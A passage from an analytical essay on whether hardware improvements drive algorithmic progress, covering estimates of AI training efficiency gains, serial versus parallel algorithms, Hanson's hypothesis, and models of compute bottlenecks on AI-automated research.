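| Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Weighted average of four earlier estimates | 2.5 |
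| Ho and colleagues | Training, from published results | 2.7 |
| *The Price of Progress* (2025) | Running a model, at the same benchmark score | 3 |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) | All training, including gains from better data | 10 |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Training to a level of capability that earlier models had reached | 60 |

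Much of the spread comes from differences in what the estimates count as algorithmic progress. The lowest estimate excludes better training data, while Epoch AI's includes it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the methods and data of 2019 with those of recent years and traced most of the gain to data, though they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less. The estimate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) covers developers who are catching up. They can train on the output of stronger models, which lets them reach a given level of capability with far less computation than the first developer needed.

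These figures are all imprecise. Epoch AI's tenfold estimate is a best guess with an 80% interval from two to 50, and the studies it reviews have error ranges that together run from 1.1 to 300. The inference figure in *The Price of Progress* rests on better price data but fewer models. The paper reports that the price of a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The factor is about three after restricting the comparison to open models, to limit the effect of changing profit margins, and dividing out the effect of cheaper hardware. For one test of graduate-level science questions, Tadepalli reports a factor of 3.2, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8.

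Hardware improved more slowly than algorithms. Tadepalli estimates that hardware price-performance grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Pilz and colleagues estimate that it doubled every two years, or about 1.4 a year. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, those rates give gains of 18-fold and 45-fold. Multiplying the higher figure by the tenfold gain from lower-precision arithmetic gives 450-fold, still well below the 3,360-fold gain from algorithms. For small training runs, however, Gundlach and colleagues put the algorithmic gain at only about 20-fold, no better than hardware, because the most important innovations save more compute at larger scales.

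Some algorithmic progress in AI has also created serial work. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, gave the same benefit as a tenfold increase in training computation. But each answer takes much more computation, and longer reasoning makes users wait longer unless the model generates tokens faster.

### More spending or better hardware

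Better price-performance and larger budgets both give a developer more computation:

computation = spending × computation per dollar

Only the second term measures progress in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite figures showing that the computation used to train notable AI models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If price-performance improved 1.3-fold a year, the remaining factor of 3.2 came from larger budgets and longer training runs, and cheaper hardware accounts for only about a fifth of the growth, measured in doublings. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

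In the wider economy the proportions were reversed. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) estimates the total US stock of computing power from investment in computers and the falling price of computation. The stock grew almost entirely because computation became cheaper, while investment rose much less. The two results are compatible because AI took a growing share of that investment. Nvidia's revenue was equivalent to 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. A sharp rise in AI computation is therefore poor evidence that hardware was improving faster.

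### Serial speed against better methods

For customers with serial work, the relevant comparison is between faster cores and better methods. The table leaves out price and spending.

| Source of improvement | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Serial speed of common PC processors | 1996–2004 | 52% |
| Serial speed of common PC processors | 2004–2012 | 21% |
| Linear programming methods | 2001–2020 | 12% |
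| Integer programming methods | 2001–2020 | 22% |
| Median textbook algorithm, 1 million items | From 1940 | 15% |
| Language-model training methods | 2012–2023 | 110% |

Until 2004, people with ordinary textbook problems usually gained more from each new processor than from research on algorithms. Linear programming was an exception, since Bixby found that algorithms and hardware contributed equally in the 1990s. After 2004 the gap closed, and integer programming algorithms improved slightly faster than serial speed. If customers bought processors only to get answers sooner, paying for a better solver became relatively more attractive. The large gains in AI training are less relevant to the choice between a faster processor and a better solver, because training is mostly parallel work.

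A faster core also has advantages that these rates do not measure. It speeds up nearly every program a customer owns, including old ones that nobody can rewrite, whereas a new sorting algorithm helps only with sorting. Hardware improved steadily enough for buyers to plan around, while algorithmic improvements were large but infrequent, and around half of the algorithm families had hardly any. Algorithms also eventually reach a limit. Any exact algorithm for the maximum subarray problem has to read every number in the list at least once, so none can be much faster than Kadane's, and getting the answer sooner has required a faster processor or more processors since 1982.

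## Whether hardware gains cause algorithmic gains

If researchers need fast machines to find good algorithms, some of the progress usually credited to algorithms depends on hardware. Comparing the growth rates of the two as if they were independent would then overstate how easily customers with serial work could have replaced faster cores with better algorithms.

In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson asked why hardware and algorithms had improved at roughly similar rates. Huge, tightly coordinated companies make hardware, while algorithms come mostly from small groups of specialists who watch and copy one another. Hanson doubted that two such different processes would keep pace by chance and considered four explanations:

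- Both are digital technologies, which lend themselves to formal reasoning. But plenty of other digital technologies improve more slowly.
- Both fields benefit from better software tools, although people who describe the two fields seldom give such tools much weight.
- New algorithms make each generation of hardware possible. Hanson had not heard this from people who knew the industry.
- Better hardware lets researchers try more ideas for algorithms, and some of those ideas work. Hanson favoured this explanation because it roughly matched what he had heard about how people design algorithms.

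The two rates are less similar than they sound. In one of Hanson's examples, simulations of many bodies attracting one another, hardware contributed a factor of 10 million over 30 years and algorithms a factor of 10 billion. The annual gains, 71% and 115%, look comparable, but the totals differ a thousandfold. The examples also favoured problems where progress was fast. Hanson drew on Katja Grace's data, and *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* reports that Grace considered these estimates optimistic. About half of the textbook algorithm families that Sherry and Thompson studied hardly improved. There may be little coincidence to explain, but hardware could cause algorithmic gains even if the two rates differ.

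### Trying ideas and repaying overhead

In integer programming, for example, faster machines could help researchers find algorithms. A researcher with an idea for a better solver has to test it on many hard problems. With 240 problems and a limit of 24 hours for each, one test could take 240 days of processor time. On a machine a twentieth as fast, the same test could take 13 years, so researchers would try fewer ideas or use easier problems.

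Hanson later suggested that people may already have known the better algorithms but had no machines large enough to make them worthwhile. Suppose one method takes n² steps for n items and another takes 1,000n. In a minute, a computer that performs 10,000 steps a second can handle about 775 items with the first method and 600 with the second. A computer 100 times as fast can handle about 7,700 with the first and 60,000 with the second. For 60,000 items, the first method would need 60 times as many steps as the second. Switching to the second method on the faster computer therefore seems to bring a 60-fold algorithmic gain, even though the method was already known when the slower computer was in use.

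This kind of delay seems uncommon among textbook algorithms, because newer methods generally don't have larger constants. Sherry and Thompson found that when a polynomial method replaced an exponential one, its constants were on average 28% smaller. Some fast methods need more memory, but *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (2025) finds a trade-off between time and memory in only 17% of problem families. In the rest, one known algorithm is at least as good as the others in both time and memory.

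In the time leap experiment on SAT solvers, the new solvers beat the old ones even on the 1999 computer, so they would have been useful in 1999, but their advantage was much larger on the 2019 computer. Faster hardware made the better algorithms more valuable, but the experiment can't show whether researchers with 1999 computers would have found them.

### Objections from chip design and lower bounds

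Some of Hanson's readers thought he had dismissed the influence of algorithms on hardware too quickly. Chip designers use software to lay out circuits, prepare masks, and correct for interference between very small features. Factories use it to find faults in images far too large for people to inspect. Another reader replied that existing programs could design 5-nanometre chips and that the industry was waiting for physicists and chemists. Both views could be right, since chipmakers may need better algorithms for each generation of chips even if something else determines when each one arrives.

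Other readers pointed out that faster hardware cannot help anyone find a dramatically better algorithm for a problem if the best one known is already close to the limit. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that around half of the problems surveyed already have algorithms whose number of steps grows as slowly as possible as the input gets larger. Progress on those problems would have stopped regardless of changes in hardware.

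Faster hardware could also cause algorithmic progress by giving programmers a reason to look for better methods. A complicated algorithm may bring no benefit until someone has a large problem to solve, and faster computers encourage people to attempt larger problems. A reader suggested that steady progress could also come from the regular supply of graduate students who need results to publish. That supply depends more on universities and research funding than on processor speed.

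### Serial and parallel algorithms since the 1970s

Hanson predicted from his preferred explanation that serial algorithms would improve more slowly while parallel ones kept their pace, because by 2013 gains had slowed in serial hardware but not in parallel hardware. He expected a further slowdown in algorithms once parallel hardware also slowed. In *Slowing Computer Gains*, he puts a large hardware slowdown at around 2035, when the energy used per operation will approach the minimum needed to erase a bit. Designers could then reduce energy use further only by erasing fewer bits, which requires slower switching.

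Even if hardware gains cause algorithmic gains, slower progress in single cores doesn't necessarily slow progress in serial algorithms. A researcher can test a serial solver on 240 problems at once by using 240 processors, so cheap parallel hardware can speed up research on serial algorithms. Slower progress in single cores would matter more if each experiment depended on the result of the last, or if serial methods needed faster cores before their benefits outweighed their overhead.

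The history of exact algorithms doesn't fit the prediction well. Li and colleagues report that progress in exact serial algorithms peaked in the 1970s and in parallel algorithms in the 1980s, both well before single-core gains slowed in the mid-2000s. Tontici (2024), in *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, found that more problems have had parallel improvements than sequential ones since the 1980s. The slowdown in serial hardware can't have caused this pattern, which began about 20 years earlier, so it isn't the support for Hanson that it may appear to be.

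Fast hardware can apparently discourage algorithmic research as well as help it. Research on parallel algorithms was intense in the 1980s but almost died out in the mid-1990s, according to insideHPC's *Parallel Algorithms Reconsidered* (2015), which summarizes a talk by the computer scientist Peter Sanders. Single cores were then getting about 50% faster every year, so programmers could often wait for a better processor instead of parallelizing their programs. Sanders argued for reviving the research because parallel processing had become mandatory for demanding programs.

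In each decade since the 1970s, approximate methods, which give up some accuracy for speed, have brought large gains on about 8% to 12% of the 118 problems Li and colleagues examined. The best-known example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of places. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time, while an approximate method can take minutes to find a route through 100,000 stops that is at most 1.5 times the shortest length. Researchers may have turned to approximation because exact methods had stopped improving, and that explanation again requires no change in hardware.

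Linear programming offers a closer look at the period around 2004. The table converts the speedups from earlier studies into annual rates.

| Period | Gain from better algorithms | Gain from serial hardware |
|---|---|---|
| About 1988–2003 | 58% | 58% |
| 1997–2001 | 23% | 52% |
| 2001–2020 | 12% | 16% |

Between the first and last periods, both rates fell sharply, as we would expect from Hanson's explanation. However, algorithmic gains seem to have slowed by the late 1990s, when processors were still improving quickly. The three rows also use different sets of problems, and large problems gained far more than the average between 1997 and 2001. Algorithmic gains may instead have slowed because the easier improvements ran out. For integer programming, the comparison of solvers from 2001 and 2020 doesn't give separate rates for the years before and after the processor slowdown.

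Nobody appears to have tested the prediction directly. A good test would take serial and parallel solvers for the same tasks, released every year or two from about 1990 to 2025, and run them all on one modern computer, using problems that none of their designers had used for tuning. If Hanson was right, improvement should have slowed more for the serial methods than for the parallel ones after about 2005. Running the same programs on an old computer too would show which methods depended on better hardware. Even then, the slowdown could have another cause, such as programmers moving to parallel work because companies had begun paying for it.

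### Gains that grow with scale

Research on language models provides stronger evidence that algorithmic gains depend on the amount of computation. Gundlach and colleagues first tested changes to the details of a small model, such as how it keeps track of word order. Most saved less than half of the training computation. The separate gains from all the changes, including the move to a newer type of network, multiply to 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because they overlapped. Including estimates from other research for better data and other innovations brings the total to about 76-fold, far below the published estimate of 22,000-fold.

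Much of the difference could come from the newer type of network. Before 2017, researchers often used LSTMs, which work through a text one word at a time. Transformers, which can process all the words of a training text in parallel, then replaced them. Suppose the avoidable error of each falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

LSTM error = a × C^(−α)
Transformer error = b × C^(−β)

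Setting the errors equal shows how much more computation an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with C:

gain = k × C^(β/α − 1)

Here k is a constant. The Transformer saves the same proportion of computation at every scale if α and β are equal, and a larger proportion as C grows if β is larger. In the experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation at an easy target and 29 times less at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times more efficient at the scale of large training runs in 2023. A better balance between model size and data, which also matters more at large scale, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the gain they reconstructed, measured in doublings.

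Algorithms can therefore seem to improve every year without anyone inventing a new one. If developers keep training the same modern Transformer with 4.1 times as much computation each year, its advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its advantage over a standard Transformer stays at a factor of two, so that comparison shows no progress. A researcher who measures progress against the LSTM would credit algorithms with gains that depend on buying or building more hardware.

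The size of this effect is uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ calculations, while the conclusions concern models trained with up to 10²³. The 63% figure implies that the gain grows 2.2-fold with each tenfold increase in computation, and 54-fold over five such increases. If the exponent were a quarter smaller, the gain would grow only 20-fold over the same range. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the reconstructed gain. However, LSTMs may also scale better with more careful tuning.

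Better data is a rival explanation. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the year before its article without much growth in training computation, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. Both explanations could be true, and better data may matter more at larger scales.

Transformers already had a several-fold advantage in small experiments, so nobody needed a 2023 computer to notice that they were promising. More hardware mainly made the idea more valuable. Other ideas may look useless until someone tries them at a large scale, and researchers with small machines would never find them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies the need for large-scale experiments as a central disagreement about how quickly AI could improve through algorithms alone.

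### Whether computation limits AI research

Hanson's question has practical consequences when AI systems do much of the work of AI research. If hardware limits the discovery of algorithms, more or better researchers will bring little progress without more chips. Experiments already use most of the computation for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into final training runs.

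Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a model that comes close to turning Hanson's explanation into an equation:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms, E is the computation used for experiments, and c is a constant. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. (This β is unrelated to the one for Transformers.) Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of c × E^λ / A^β. For that rate to stay steady, A^β must grow as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

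growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If λ and β were equal, algorithms would improve as fast as experimental computation grew. If computation grew half as fast, algorithms would eventually improve half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that a slowdown in line with OpenAI's own spending projections would delay AI systems with a 50% success rate on month-long software tasks from 2029 to 2033. But their model assumes that experimental computation is the only input that matters, which they acknowledge is contestable. E also grows when companies spend more, so chip improvements account for only part of the algorithmic progress in the equation.

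Economists usually allow researchers and computation to substitute for each other to some extent. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the argument with a standard formula. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

pace of progress = [½ × L^(−0.2) + ½ × E^(−0.2)]^(−5)

where L is research labour and both inputs start at 1. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and 1,000 times as much makes it about 10 times as fast. Even unlimited labour cannot raise it more than 32-fold unless E grows. Forethought gives the limit as about 30. A 30-fold acceleration would still be enormous, so a bottleneck of this kind could leave room for a lot of progress on existing hardware.

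The exponent is the main uncertainty. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that labour and computation are strong substitutes in one model, but that labour can hardly replace computation in another, which assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says the evidence is mixed and that it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in this way.

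Good judgement about which experiments to run could reduce the need for hardware. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this judgement on eight AI research tasks. An AI model or a human expert designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computation on one Nvidia H100 chip. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with that computation as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At the rates of hardware improvement given earlier, computation per dollar would take about two and a half to three years to increase by the same factor.

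The budget was serial because researchers could run only one experiment at a time, and they used each result to choose the next. Doubling the hours lets a researcher learn from more rounds of results, whereas adding a second chip only allows more experiments in each round. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore warn that serial and parallel computation are not interchangeable. AI research may create some demand for faster serial computation, but it needs whole experiments on a GPU to run faster, and each experiment can use many parallel calculations.

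More thinking between experiments may also help. When an earlier model, Opus 5.0, had to keep reasoning while experiments ran, its estimated efficiency rose by 38%, but the interval extended from a 14% loss to a 118% gain. The tasks were also easier to score than most research. The two models tested were roughly half as efficient on versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

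*TasteVal* weakens the idea that hardware sets a fixed pace for algorithmic progress, but hardware still limits that progress. A researcher who is twice as efficient gets twice as much from the available computation and still benefits from more. The AI models succeeded mostly by tuning or combining known methods, which the human experts also did. Another AI model reviewed 540 submissions and found none with a component missing from the existing literature.

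*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomising computing budgets, which would be a much better test. If otherwise similar research teams received different amounts of computation, the difference in their results would show how much hardware contributes to finding algorithms. Ordinary records can't isolate this effect because successful laboratories tend to attract both good researchers and money for chips.

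### Dividing the credit

If hardware helps researchers find algorithms, the usual split between a hardware factor and an algorithm factor doesn't show how good the programs would have been if hardware had never improved.

Integer programming became 1,000 times faster from 2001 to 2020. Better hardware contributed a factor of 20, which is 43% of the speedup measured in doublings. Nobody has a good estimate of how much researchers would have improved their algorithms with 2001 computers, but suppose, for illustration, that the improvement would have been only tenfold. The total speedup would then have been 10 instead of 1,000, so 67% of the doublings would have depended on better hardware, rather than 43%.

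The share credited to algorithms may also be too low, because chip designers use algorithms. If hardware would have improved only tenfold without better algorithms, 67% of the doublings depended on algorithms as well. The two shares then add up to more than 100%, because some of the gains depended on both.

Hanson concluded that governments should prefer to subsidise hardware research, since algorithmic gains would follow anyway, perhaps a little later. The evidence supports this only for some kinds of work. Language models improved a lot from running known ideas at larger scale, mostly on parallel hardware. For exact serial algorithms, much of the progress came in the 1970s on very slow machines, and Kadane's method for the maximum subarray problem needed no fast computer. Demand for faster cores may have helped programmers develop better solvers, but the records of serial algorithms don't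 show that those gains depended on it.
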